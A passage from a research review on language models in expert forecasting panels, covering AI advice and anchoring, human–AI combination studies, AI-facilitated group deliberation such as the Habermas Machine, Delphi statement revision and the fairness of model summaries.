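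The trial can't show how much participants discounted the biased assistant's advice. They didn't record an estimate before consulting the assistant, so nobody can calculate their weight of advice. They may also have seen different numbers from those in the table, since the models' answers vary between conversations.

Despite this result, biased advice could harm experts. An engineer who already knows that around 35 pumps fail in a normal year gains nothing from a rough order of magnitude, and could make their estimate much worse by moving it toward 200.

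### What the control group can't isolate

The researchers gave the control group a weak chatbot so that everyone would put in similar effort. This makes it unlikely that just opening a chat window and typing a question explains the gain. But the control assistant was less capable and also gave no numbers, and the trial can't separate the effects of these two differences. A group using GPT-4 Turbo with instructions not to forecast would have helped separate them. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes that the mechanism behind the gain remains unknown.

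Every group had an assistant, so the weak chatbot may have made the control group perform worse than it would have alone. Schoenegger and colleagues mention this possibility but think it unlikely.

The researchers had also expected weaker forecasters to benefit more, but found no difference. They judged skill from three probability questions and from guesses about other participants' answers. In the control group, the half rated more skilled was not significantly more accurate on the six main questions. Because the measure barely separated good forecasters from bad ones, the comparison can't show whether the two groups respond differently to advice.

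The models are also old now. GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended in April 2023, and the assistants had no internet access. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting to chess, where they say adding a human partner to a computer made the key difference for only about ten years, until 2004. The best forecasting systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters, so a good assistant would be more accurate than most of its users, and the main risk may be that users don't follow its advice closely enough.

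### A pilot with newer models

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, tested people with newer models on Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. The main analysis covers 77 adults in Berkeley, who worked in teams of three but entered individual forecasts. Some teams had no AI, and the others had one of four models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 3 Pro.

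The people without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147. The four models on their own averaged 0.055, and the market scored 0.035. Ming then sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| How people used the model | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly adopted its answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Checked a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 0.038 |

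Weighted by the number of people, these scores average about 0.136 for everyone with AI, which is only slightly better than having no AI and far worse than the models alone. The people who checked an existing guess did worse than if they had answered 50 percent every time. Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to support their own reasoning rather than challenge it.

This should worry anyone planning to show panelists a model's estimate after their first round, but the evidence is weak. Ming sorted people into these categories afterwards, based on how they had worked. Teammates also influence one another, and nine people could come from as few as three teams. People who use a model to confirm a guess may also be worse forecasters to begin with. Ming calls the study a pilot and is preparing a larger one that will, where possible, assign people to ways of using the model.

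A separate group of 30 people worked with a version of the weakest model that asked questions but never gave answers. Those who would probably have copied its answer scored 0.149, no better than people without AI. This suggests that the copiers' gain came from the model's numbers and that the conversation contributed little, contrary to what Schoenegger and colleagues propose. But a better model might ask more useful questions. Thirty percent of this group reasoned back and forth with the model, compared with 21 percent in the main study, and those people scored 0.042. Nearly everyone in the group rated their satisfaction at 1 or 2 out of 10.

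Picking the cleverest panelists might not make AI-assisted estimates more accurate. Among people who had help from AI, scores on reasoning tests didn't predict accuracy, but scores on a questionnaire about seeing things from other people's perspectives did, though only moderately (a correlation of −0.32 with error).

### How people weigh a number from AI

Liu and Sinchaisri ran an experiment closer to a panel's procedure. Sixty-nine participants, recruited through a university course, played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant program. In each round they gave a first estimate, saw one or two recommendations, and gave a final estimate. The researchers wrote the recommendations in advance and labeled them as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

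When participants saw recommendations from both AI systems, they gave about a third of the weight to their own estimate and the rest to the AI, as they would if they considered all three numbers equally accurate. Earlier research on advice, mostly about human advisors, typically found that people give too much weight to their own opinion. These participants relied less on theirs, perhaps because they knew little about running a city.

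The experiment can't show whether the label made a difference, because everyone saw the sources in the same order and with the same tasks. Participants also learned the correct answer after each of these rounds, which helps people judge an advisor but rarely happens on a real panel.

In some rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal assistant's recommendation. Some didn't try, and others tried and failed. Organizers of a real panel face a similar uncertainty, because they don't know which panelists have asked a chatbot at home. If a panelist has already consulted the same model the organizers show the group, and gives each answer a third of the weight, the model's errors carry two-thirds of the weight in the final estimate. The panelist, meanwhile, believes that two sources agree. Organizers should therefore ask panelists which models they have used.

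Panelists' first and last estimates are better evidence of a model's influence than their opinions of its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a model or another person. They rated the model as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but their donations were no different from those of people who had received no advice. The model did have a clear position, since it gave the full £97 to charity 20 times out of 20 when asked directly. However, people may be harder to influence on a question of values, such as a donation, than on a forecast.

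### Advice before or after the first estimate?

No experiment seems to have randomly varied whether people see a model's number before or after making their own estimate. Participants in Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment always gave their own estimate first, while those in the Schoenegger trial could consult the assistant before forming a view.

People can make their own estimate before or after seeing the model's, and there are arguments for either order. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment shows how strongly a number can influence people who haven't yet made an estimate. But people who estimate first can end up defending their estimate, as perhaps happened in Ming's pilot with those who only checked an existing guess.

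It is safer to collect panelists' private estimates before showing them the model's. The organizers then have judgments that the model didn't influence, and can return to them if the model's estimate turns out to be wrong. They can also calculate each panelist's weight of advice, which is impossible if panelists see the model's estimate first.

It is also unclear whether experts respond differently from novices. The skill comparison in the Schoenegger trial was too crude to tell. In a 2023 radiology experiment, AI help did not improve diagnoses overall, and according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people discounted the AI when it was right. This is consistent with experts relying too much on their own judgment, but reading a scan with AI help is quite different from estimating how often pipes break.

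### Better than the person, worse than the model

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The tasks varied widely, and most of the AI systems were not language models. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

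People who move part of the way toward a model's advice can improve their estimates and still be less accurate than the model. Suppose Ash first estimates that 30 pumps will fail, sees the model's estimate of 70 and settles on 50. If 70 pumps fail, 50 is closer than 30, but the model's estimate was exactly right. Ash's final estimate is more accurate than both earlier estimates only if the true number is between 40 and 60.

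According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, people and AI working together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were stronger than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. The second result applies to a panel that takes advice from a model better than its own members. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses came in decision tasks, while creative work showed gains. It also notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect, which could have meant that the problem was fading.

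Newer evidence suggests that it wasn't. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, covers only generative AI and draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. People gained most when the AI was better than they were, but they still did worse than the AI alone.

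The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments measure the AI alone. It also compares the combination with whichever partner scored higher in the experiment, which slightly favors that partner when the scores are close and luck determines which is higher. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor predictor of how any particular panel will do.

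*AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. On a panel, for example, the model could look up how often similar pumps have failed while the engineers judge what is unusual about this utility's pumps. The researchers did not test this division of work directly, and the experiments that used it may differ from the others in other ways.

Practice with feedback may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed 74 studies from the first meta-analysis and found tentative evidence of better results when participants learned whether they had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants also got feedback, and with losses when they didn't. Without feedback, a fluent explanation may persuade people whether or not it is correct. Organizers can give panelists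 some feedback by showing them how the model did on the seed questions before they see its advice.

### Models anchor too

A model's advice can depend on numbers that happen to be in its prompt. On a panel, these might include last year's figure, an example in the instructions or another panelist's estimate.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. Sixty have two steps. For example, the model first says whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then estimates how many it has. They ran each question 100 times with a high number, or anchor, and 100 times with a low one. They divided the gap between the two median answers by the gap between the two anchors, so 0 means no effect and 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchors did. People typically score between 0.4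 and 0.6. The other 40 questions open with an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about the weight of a pelican.

Huang and colleagues counted a two-step question as anchored if the effect was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. They counted a question with an irrelevant number as anchored if the answers changed significantly and by more than 20 percent on average. Depending on the model, 22 to 61 percent of the questions were anchored. The smallest model had the highest share, GPT-4o had 27 percent, and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, had 25 and 22 percent.

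The average anchoring index was 0.34 for GPT-4o, 0.32 for Qwen3 and 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, all below the human range, so Huang and colleagues are too harsh on the better models when they conclude that most models anchor at least as strongly as people do. The index also ignores direction, so it counts answers that moved away from the anchor as anchoring. And a model may reasonably use the number in a two-step question as a hint, since someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords may have a reason for choosing that figure. Irrelevant numbers are a clearer test of bias, and they affected Qwen3 on only 5 percent of questions, compared with 33 percent for the numbers in two-step questions.

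The obvious remedies for anchoring didn't work well on the two small models they were tried on. Telling a model to think carefully made anchoring slightly more common. Giving Llama 3.1 8B background knowledge raised the share of anchored questions from 35 to 51 percent, so a dossier of evidence may not prevent anchoring. Having the model set a standard for its answer and reason from it reduced the share to 25 percent on Llama but made no real difference on Qwen2.5 7B.

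The researchers also looked for the anchoring effect inside Llama 3.1 8B. They disrupted the model's processing of the prompt, restored its internal activity one layer at a time, and checked which restorations brought back the original answer. The anchor had an effect only in layers before the middle of the network. They think reasoning helps because later information can dilute this early and fairly shallow influence.

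*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) used a more sensitive method on six small, old models. For questions such as what percentage of United Nations members are Asian countries, it calculated the probability that a model gives to every whole number from 0 to 100, which can reveal a shift too small to notice in a single answer. Replacing a 10 in the prompt with a 65 raised the models' expected answers by a median of 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 points among the people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and nobody would put these models on a panel today.

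### One test, 2,430 versions

Results like these depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of one anchoring test, each of which a researcher could defend. The versions covered every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a typical answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers.

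The anchoring index ranged from below zero, where answers moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could choose among the versions to report that models anchor like people, don't anchor at all, or do the reverse. Even a result that holds for three models from different companies could come from selectively choosing questions and prompts. Vaccaro presents this as an illustration and doesn't estimate how strongly models anchor in general.

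A published anchoring rate is therefore a poor guide to how much the panel's own model and prompt will anchor. An organizer would do better to run the actual prompt several times, with the suspected anchor high, low and absent, and compare the answers.

### Do models learn from human forecasts?

A model can also give a good number too little weight. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested this with 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news items. Each model gave a forecast, read the news and forecast again, and the study compared the change with how the human forecasters on Metaculus had moved. The best model moved in the same direction as the humans, or stayed put when they did, only 35 percent of the time. In a further test, adding the human forecast to the prompt did not measurably improve the models' updates.

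The format probably made the models look less responsive than they were. They answered on a scale from 1 to 10, while the test counted even a tiny change in the human forecast as a move. A model had no obvious way to go from 60 to 62 percent. When asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model agreed with the humans 49 percent of the time. All the models were also very small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

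Larger models respond to other forecasts, as GPT-4 and Claude 2 did in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found that three different leading models improved after reviewing one another's forecasts, while copies of the same model did not.

It is sensible to follow a good market price, as GPT-4.5 did on ForecastBench, because the price's errors are small and the best weight on it is close to 1. It is harder to tell whether GPT-4.5 was judging the price or just anchoring on it. Researchers could test this by giving a model a false price and seeing whether it follows that one just as closely. Without such a test, it is safest to have a model give its first estimate before it sees anyone else's, as IDEA already requires of human panelists.

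## Can a language model facilitate a group's discussion?

A language model can get people to share more of what they know, but it is less clear that this improves their decisions. One large experiment found no improvement. In another, the share of groups that agreed on the right answer rose from 33 to 57 percent, mainly because more groups reached agreement. None of the main studies elicited probabilities from experts. Most used paid online participants, and the one with an expert panel asked its members how far they agreed with written statements.

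### Steering the process or supplying content

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process interventions from content interventions. A process intervention shapes how the group works, for example by keeping time, inviting a quiet member to speak or summarizing the discussion. A content intervention adds the facilitator's own information or judgment, such as a recommendation.

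In the water utility example, asking what could push the number of failed pumps as high as 200 is a process intervention, while telling the panel that old pumps fail three times as often would be a content intervention. A model that sticks to process can't anchor the panel with a number of its own. The distinction is less clear in practice, because anyone who summarizes a discussion decides which facts to repeat.

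Software already handles simple facilitation tasks in public consultations. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes discussions held in six middle-income countries on a Stanford University platform. The platform managed the speaking queue, prompted people who hadn't spoken, intervened when someone was uncivil, and moved groups of eight to ten people through the agenda.

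Researchers use hidden profile tasks, where members have to pool what they know, to test whether process interventions improve decisions. In a task from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), three people choose a professor from three candidates. Each candidate has ten attributes, such as teaching and funding, rated average, good or exceptional. The right choice is the candidate with the most exceptional ratings. Everyone sees the ratings for four attributes, and each member also sees two that nobody else sees.

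| Exceptional ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The whole group | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member starts with a different favorite. Member 2 can work out that A is best only after learning three facts, two from Member 1 and one from Member 3. Groups often fail at such tasks because they keep discussing what everyone already knows, defend their first favorites, or never hear from a quiet member.

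In a good discussion, the group brings out a wide range of facts, involves everyone, takes dissent seriously and reaches an accurate answer. Researchers have to measure these aspects of deliberation quality separately, because a group can do well on one and badly on another.

### More facts, same decisions

Alsobay and colleagues had 281 groups of five choose which of three fictional cities should host a sports event. Each city had ten facts about it, each favorable, unfavorable or neutral. Based on all the facts, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw only 14 or 15 of the 30 facts, selected so that Myloria looked best to all five.

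The groups had ten minutes to discuss the choice by text chat. Alsobay and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of four conditions:

- no facilitator
- a single message at the start, encouraging everyone to share what they knew
- a sixth participant acting as facilitator
- OpenAI's GPT-4o acting as facilitator

The human facilitators and GPT-4o got the same core instructions, which were to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons. Neither had any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

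Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no facilitator, 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator, and 1.6 more than groups that got the single message. The human facilitators made no clear difference. One likely reason GPT-4o did better than they did is that it called on people more often, addressing a particular member in 68 percent of its messages, compared with 25 percent for the human facilitators. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of the groups with GPT-4o and 39 percent of those with no facilitator.

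In the experiment, the model drew out more information than an untrained person given the same written instructions. This is some evidence on whether good documentation is enough for a facilitator, but the experiment didn't include professional facilitators, who typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day in the United States.

The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. Groups with no facilitator chose Eldoron 31 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for groups with the single message, 30 percent with a human facilitator and 23 percent with GPT-4o. These differences could easily be due to chance. Even so, the 95 percent interval for GPT-4o's effect, calculated from these figures, runs from about 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the experiment is unlikely to have missed a large benefit.

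The groups' main problem was how they used the facts. Alsobay and colleagues calculated which city each group would have chosen by adding up the pros and cons its members mentioned. Eldoron, the best city, would have won in 63 percent of the groups with GPT-4o and 60 percent of those with no facilitator. Most groups therefore had enough information in the chat to find the best city, but many still chose another. When groups decided between Eldoron and Myloria, a point for Myloria carried almost twice as much weight as a point for Eldoron, perhaps because every member started out preferring Myloria.

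The scoring is open to question, since nobody told participants to count all facts equally, and someone could reasonably care more about public transportation than comfortable breezes. But such preferences wouldn't explain why facts about the city everyone had first favored counted for so much more.

Participants' own impressions reflected little of this, and they rated their discussions about equally productive in all four conditions. They thought GPT-4o was better than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarizing information, but also more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the human facilitators, and some people felt rushed or singled out. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends judging such systems by the quality of the deliberation rather than by user satisfaction, and this experiment supports that advice.

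### Intervening only when it might help

Córdova and colleagues tried a more selective facilitator with 138 groups of three, using the hiring task. Whenever someone posted a message, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100 how helpful a summary, a nudge to a quiet member and a devil's advocate message would each be at that moment. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote the highest-scoring message in fewer than 75 words. If anyone posted in the meantime, the system discarded the draft and started again.

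A third of the groups had no facilitator, a third had a shared facilitator whose messages everyone could see, and in the remaining third each member had a private facilitator whose messages nobody else saw. All three members voted for the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups with no facilitator, and in 26 of 46 with each kind of facilitator. The improvement is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009 for the two kinds combined).

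GPT-5 was not given the candidates' ratings in advance, but the shared facilitator's prompt listed which member held information on which attributes, so it could ask the right person about teaching or funding. A facilitator on an expert panel wouldn't have such a list, because the organizer rarely knows what each panelist has heard, for example about a batch of aging pumps.

The summaries also included a running count of each candidate's exceptional ratings. The right candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, so keeping this count was much of the group's task. Experts estimating how many pumps will fail have no such rule for finding the right answer.

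The shared facilitator seems better suited to a panel than the private one. Groups that used it brought up an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups with no facilitator. The private version had no clear effect on this number, although its groups spent less of their discussion repeating what everyone knew. Participants also liked the shared version more, and some in the private condition disliked that members got different messages. On a real panel, shared messages would also let everyone check what the model said.

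### How much of the gain was agreement?

Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if the vote was unanimous, so a two-to-one vote for the right candidate counted as a failure. Groups with a facilitator were far more likely to be unanimous. The odds ratios that the study reports imply these counts:

| Outcome | No facilitator | Private facilitator | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
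| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Not unanimous | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Unanimous groups were only slightly more likely to be right if they had a facilitator. If 65 percent of unanimous groups had been right in every condition, there would still have been 24 or 25 correct groups with each kind of facilitator, instead of 26. By this rough calculation, the increase in unanimous groups accounts for nine or ten of the 11 additional correct groups, and their greater accuracy for the other one or two.

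There were 14 or 15 more unanimous groups with a facilitator than without one, including 11 more that were right and three or four more that were wrong. Agreeing on a candidate at random would have added only about five right ones, so the facilitators may have done more than push people to agree on any candidate. But many of these groups might have had a two-to-one majority for the right candidate even without a facilitator, and the study doesn't report how the split groups voted.

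The result depends heavily on this. If all 23 split groups with no facilitator had a majority for the right candidate, majority voting would have given the right answer in 38 of the 46 groups with no facilitator, more than the groups with a facilitator could have achieved. If none of the 23 had such a majority, the facilitators' advantage would be at least as large as reported. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

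Bringing out more facts explains little of the improvement. In the study's supplementary data, all three members had seen enough ratings by the end of the discussion to identify the right candidate in 15 groups with no facilitator, 12 with a private one and 19 with a shared one. If groups with a facilitator had been only as likely to vote correctly as groups without one in which the same number of members had enough information, about 15 groups with a private facilitator and 16 or 17 with a shared one would have been correct, far fewer than the actual 26.

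Better use of the facts could explain more of it, since a running count makes it easier to see which candidate is ahead. Some members also seem to have gone along with the others. In 11 of the groups with a facilitator, no member had seen enough to single out the right candidate, yet six of those groups chose that candidate unanimously. Without a facilitator, only one of eight such groups did so. There are too few groups to conclude much, but this is what one would expect if a facilitator makes people more willing to agree.

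The payment rule may have strengthened this tendency. Each member earned a $1.50 bonus only if all three chose the right candidate, so a member who held out alone could not earn it. The same rule applied in every condition, but groups with a facilitator exchanged about 60 percent more messages agreeing with a choice.

When a panel gives estimates, agreement may not be a benefit. IDEA's discussion is explicitly not meant to produce it, and decision-makers can learn from a split that the experts see the problem differently. If a facilitator makes the estimates converge without teaching the panelists anything, the result will look more certain than it should. An organizer should therefore check whether the second-round estimates are more accurate, not just more similar.

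### Why did only one experiment find better decisions?

The two experiments differ in almost every way that might matter, so they can't show which difference was responsible.

| | City experiment | Hiring experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 5 | 3 |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Timing of messages | Every 90 seconds and on request | When a score exceeded 70 |
| Members' first favorites | All the same wrong city | A different candidate each |
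| Rule for the right answer | Not given | Most exceptional ratings |
| What counted as correct | A majority reported the best city | All three voted for the best candidate |
| Bonus for a correct answer | None | $1.50 each |
| Correct with no facilitator | 31% | 33% |
| Correct with a model facilitator | 23% | 57% |

The task and the measure of success are probably the most important differences. In the city experiment, 254 of the 281 groups reported a unanimous decision, so the model had little room to raise the score by increasing agreement. Half the hiring groups with no facilitator were split, so there was plenty of room to increase agreement there.

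The starting positions also made the city task harder. All five members first favored the same wrong city, so an early consensus was likely to be wrong. In the hiring groups, one member favored the right candidate from the start and only had to persuade two others, who disagreed with each other.

Better timing may have helped too, since people in the city experiment complained about disruptive messages. GPT-5 is also a much stronger model than GPT-4o. But GPT-4o got people to share more facts, which the groups then failed to use, so a stronger model with the same instructions might have had the same problem. Alsobay and colleagues suggest alternating between gathering facts and reflecting on them, or having the group rank the options in stages.

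The hiring experiment had no human facilitator and no group that received only a written reminder or a shared scorecard, so it can't show that a language model was necessary. A table for members to fill in might have worked just as well, because the right answer depended on counting.

An expert panel could resemble the groups in either experiment. Experts who have read the same literature may all lean toward the same mistake, as the city groups did. A panel with one well-informed outlier is more like the hiring groups. But panelists estimating a quantity have no list of facts to add up, and they often know one another, unlike the strangers in both experiments.

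A direct test would randomly assign expert panels to a trained human facilitator, a model or written instructions alone, and have every panel answer seed questions before and after the discussion. This would show whether facilitation made the estimates more accurate, and whether the experts narrowed their ranges more than their accuracy justified.

### Revising statements between rounds

In a Delphi study the panelists never meet, so the facilitator does most of the work between rounds. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (Nello, 2026) tested whether AI could do part of this work. Fifty clinicians, researchers and patient representatives rated 28 statements about RNA medicines, which include mRNA vaccines. A statement passed if at least 75 percent of the panelists agreed or strongly agreed with it.

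Nello randomly divided the panelists into two groups of 25. For one group, people read the comments on each failed statement and rewrote the statement. For the other, an AI system looked for references in the comments, summarized the supporting documents, retrieved relevant passages and drafted a new version. It also produced a log that explained each change and linked it to a comment or evidence. Two researchers checked every draft before the panelists saw it.

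| | Human revision | AI-assisted revision |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in round 1, before any revision | 20 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Failed statements that passed after revision | 6 of 8 | 11 of 15 |
| Passed by the end of round 2 | 26 of 28 | 24 of 28 |

The two groups disagreed about the identically worded original statements, so the group with AI-assisted revision had more failed statements to work on. This explains why its pass rate rose more, by 39 percentage points compared with 21. Nello concludes that a greater proportion of the failed statements passed after revision with the AI system, but the proportions were 73 percent with the AI system and 75 percent with human revision. With so few statements, the study found no clear difference between the two methods.

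It is also unclear how much either kind of revision helped, because no group rated the unrevised statements a second time. Some that had just missed the threshold would probably have passed a second vote without revision. In one of the system's best results, agreement rose from 7 to 12 of 16 respondents, which is exactly 75 percent.

Vague wording is an easy way to increase agreement, but more agreement doesn't make a statement more accurate. Changing "patients need ten years of monitoring" to "some patients may need long-term monitoring" would probably persuade several doubters but give a regulator much less information. Only four of the AI system's drafts needed small final edits, and in three of these a reviewer deleted a sentence beginning with "However" as unnecessary. The study doesn't report what those sentences contained, but one would expect them to express reservations.

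Nello credits the system with substantially reducing manual work, but did not measure the time or cost of either method. The reviewers had less to write but still had to check the references, summaries and new wording.

The log of changes would be useful on a panel that estimates quantities. A model could spot an ambiguity in the panelists' reasons, such as which pumps count as failed, and propose new wording for the question, with a link to the comment that prompted it. A person should still approve the change, because new wording can alter the quantity that panelists are estimating.

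### A machine for finding common ground

The best-known AI mediator, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, writes statements for a group to endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduced the system and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five.

Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system then uses the predicted rankings to simulate an election. Participants rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner, which the system uses to produce a new set of statements.

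Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election contributed more than any other component to how strongly people endorsed the statements. Simply asking a chatbot for a fair summary leaves this step out.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. This is a modest advantage over amateurs, since the mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus. The machine was also much faster, taking seconds rather than minutes.

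The process also changed people's minds. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. In another experiment, participants rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their views didn't converge. Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that mediation has this effect whoever writes the statement.

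This is a warning for anyone running an expert panel. Delphi facilitators also send panelists a digest of the group's reasons, and this experiment suggests that a digest written to win approval can bring people closer to agreement even when reading the original opinions doesn't. Agreement may be the goal on a political question, but on a factual question it is useful only if people move toward the truth, which the experiment couldn't test. The machine doesn't check facts, so it can turn a shared mistake into a well-written group statement.

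Tessler and colleagues examined whether the machine ignored minorities. People in the minority made up 29 percent of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The criticism round therefore gave them slightly more influence than their share of the group. Even so, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of the rounds, while the minority grew in only 20 to 26 percent.

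These weights come from where a statement's text falls on a scale between agreeing and disagreeing, so they don't show whether the statement includes the minority's reasons. A statement could move halfway toward Dogwood's high estimate without mentioning the aging pumps.

Critics have mostly objected to the machine's purpose. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but questions whether the approach supports the human relationships that deliberation depends on. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organized around consensus. Tessler and colleagues partly address this concern by noting that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of their disagreement.

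The objection is stronger for expert panels than for politics. Citizens often have to settle on one policy, but a panel can report that its members disagree. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that a different prompt could make the Habermas Machine highlight disagreement. Changing the prompt might not be enough, because the system would still select the statement it predicts participants will like best. A version for expert panels should instead select the statement that covers the panelists' reasons most completely.

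### Do summaries keep the minority's reasons?

A facilitator's summary may be all that panelists learn about one another's thinking, so if it leaves out an unusual reason, the others could miss the most useful fact any panelist has. In *Scalable Delphi*, for example, the model mediator mentioned an unusually high ransom estimate but not the reason for it.

The largest test of model summaries is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which covered 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. It collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI has changed people's lives. It scored how well each model's summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

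Every model scored lower at representing people who thought that most Americans disagreed with them, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The study also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, regardless of how common the people who held them thought they were. Most models represented these less well too, by an average of 0.03 to 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same sizes differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gaps.

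These gaps are small but not trivial. The best and worst of the 18 models were only 0.07 apart on the study's overall quality score, so choosing a better model may not solve the problem.

The scores are only moderately reliable. They come from a small model trained on 3,600 human judgments, and its ratings correlated with people's at about 0.48. The best of the general-purpose models tested as judges reached only about 0.20, so an organizer shouldn't rely on a second chatbot to judge whether the first one's summary is fair.

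*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* adds that summaries depend on the order in which a model receives the contributions. It cites this research for the claim, but the study's own test found no meaningful effect of order.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that model summaries of European Parliament debates were less faithful for speakers of less widely used languages, even when the models worked from official translations. Claude models also covered speeches by left-of-center parties more completely than those by other groups. On an international panel, summaries could be less faithful for members who write their reasons in a second language, though the study didn't test this.

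Human facilitators are an imperfect standard too. *A 4-Site Public Deliberation Project on the Acceptability of Youth Self-Consent* found that facilitators often presented their own version of what the group had agreed on without first asking the participants.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a panel of eight experts. Summarizing eight sets of reasons is much easier than summarizing 1,000 opinions, and a model may well include them all. But if it leaves out one expert's set, the panel loses about an eighth of its reasons, possibly including the only one that would have changed anyone's estimate.

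Small panels can largely avoid the problem by circulating everyone's reasons in full, without names, alongside the model's summary. The organizer can also show each panelist the draft summary first and ask whether it includes their main reason. This is similar to the Habermas Machine's criticism round, except that panelists check whether the summary is complete, not whether they agree with it. In the water utility example, Dogwood would notice if the summary left out the aging pumps.

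## Can a language model be a useful devil's advocate?

A language model can raise objections without risking anyone's standing in the group, but there is only weak evidence that this leads to better decisions. There is clearer evidence that people become more accurate when the model argues for the right answer and less accurate when it argues for the wrong one. A devil's advocate that attacks whatever the group believes will often argue for the wrong answer. None of the experiments below tested an expert panel giving estimates.

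### Assigned and sincere dissent

Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found modest support for assigning someone to object, and Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* likewise reports that groups in past research performed better with an assigned objector. But this research compared assigned objectors with approaches that had no organized conflict. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth instead compared assigned dissent with sincere dissent.

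Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment by Nemeth in which each participant discussed a compensation case with three others, whose messages the researchers had written in advance. One of the three argued for a much higher payment, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and used the same arguments in both conditions. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report that in their earlier comparison the assigned advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held.

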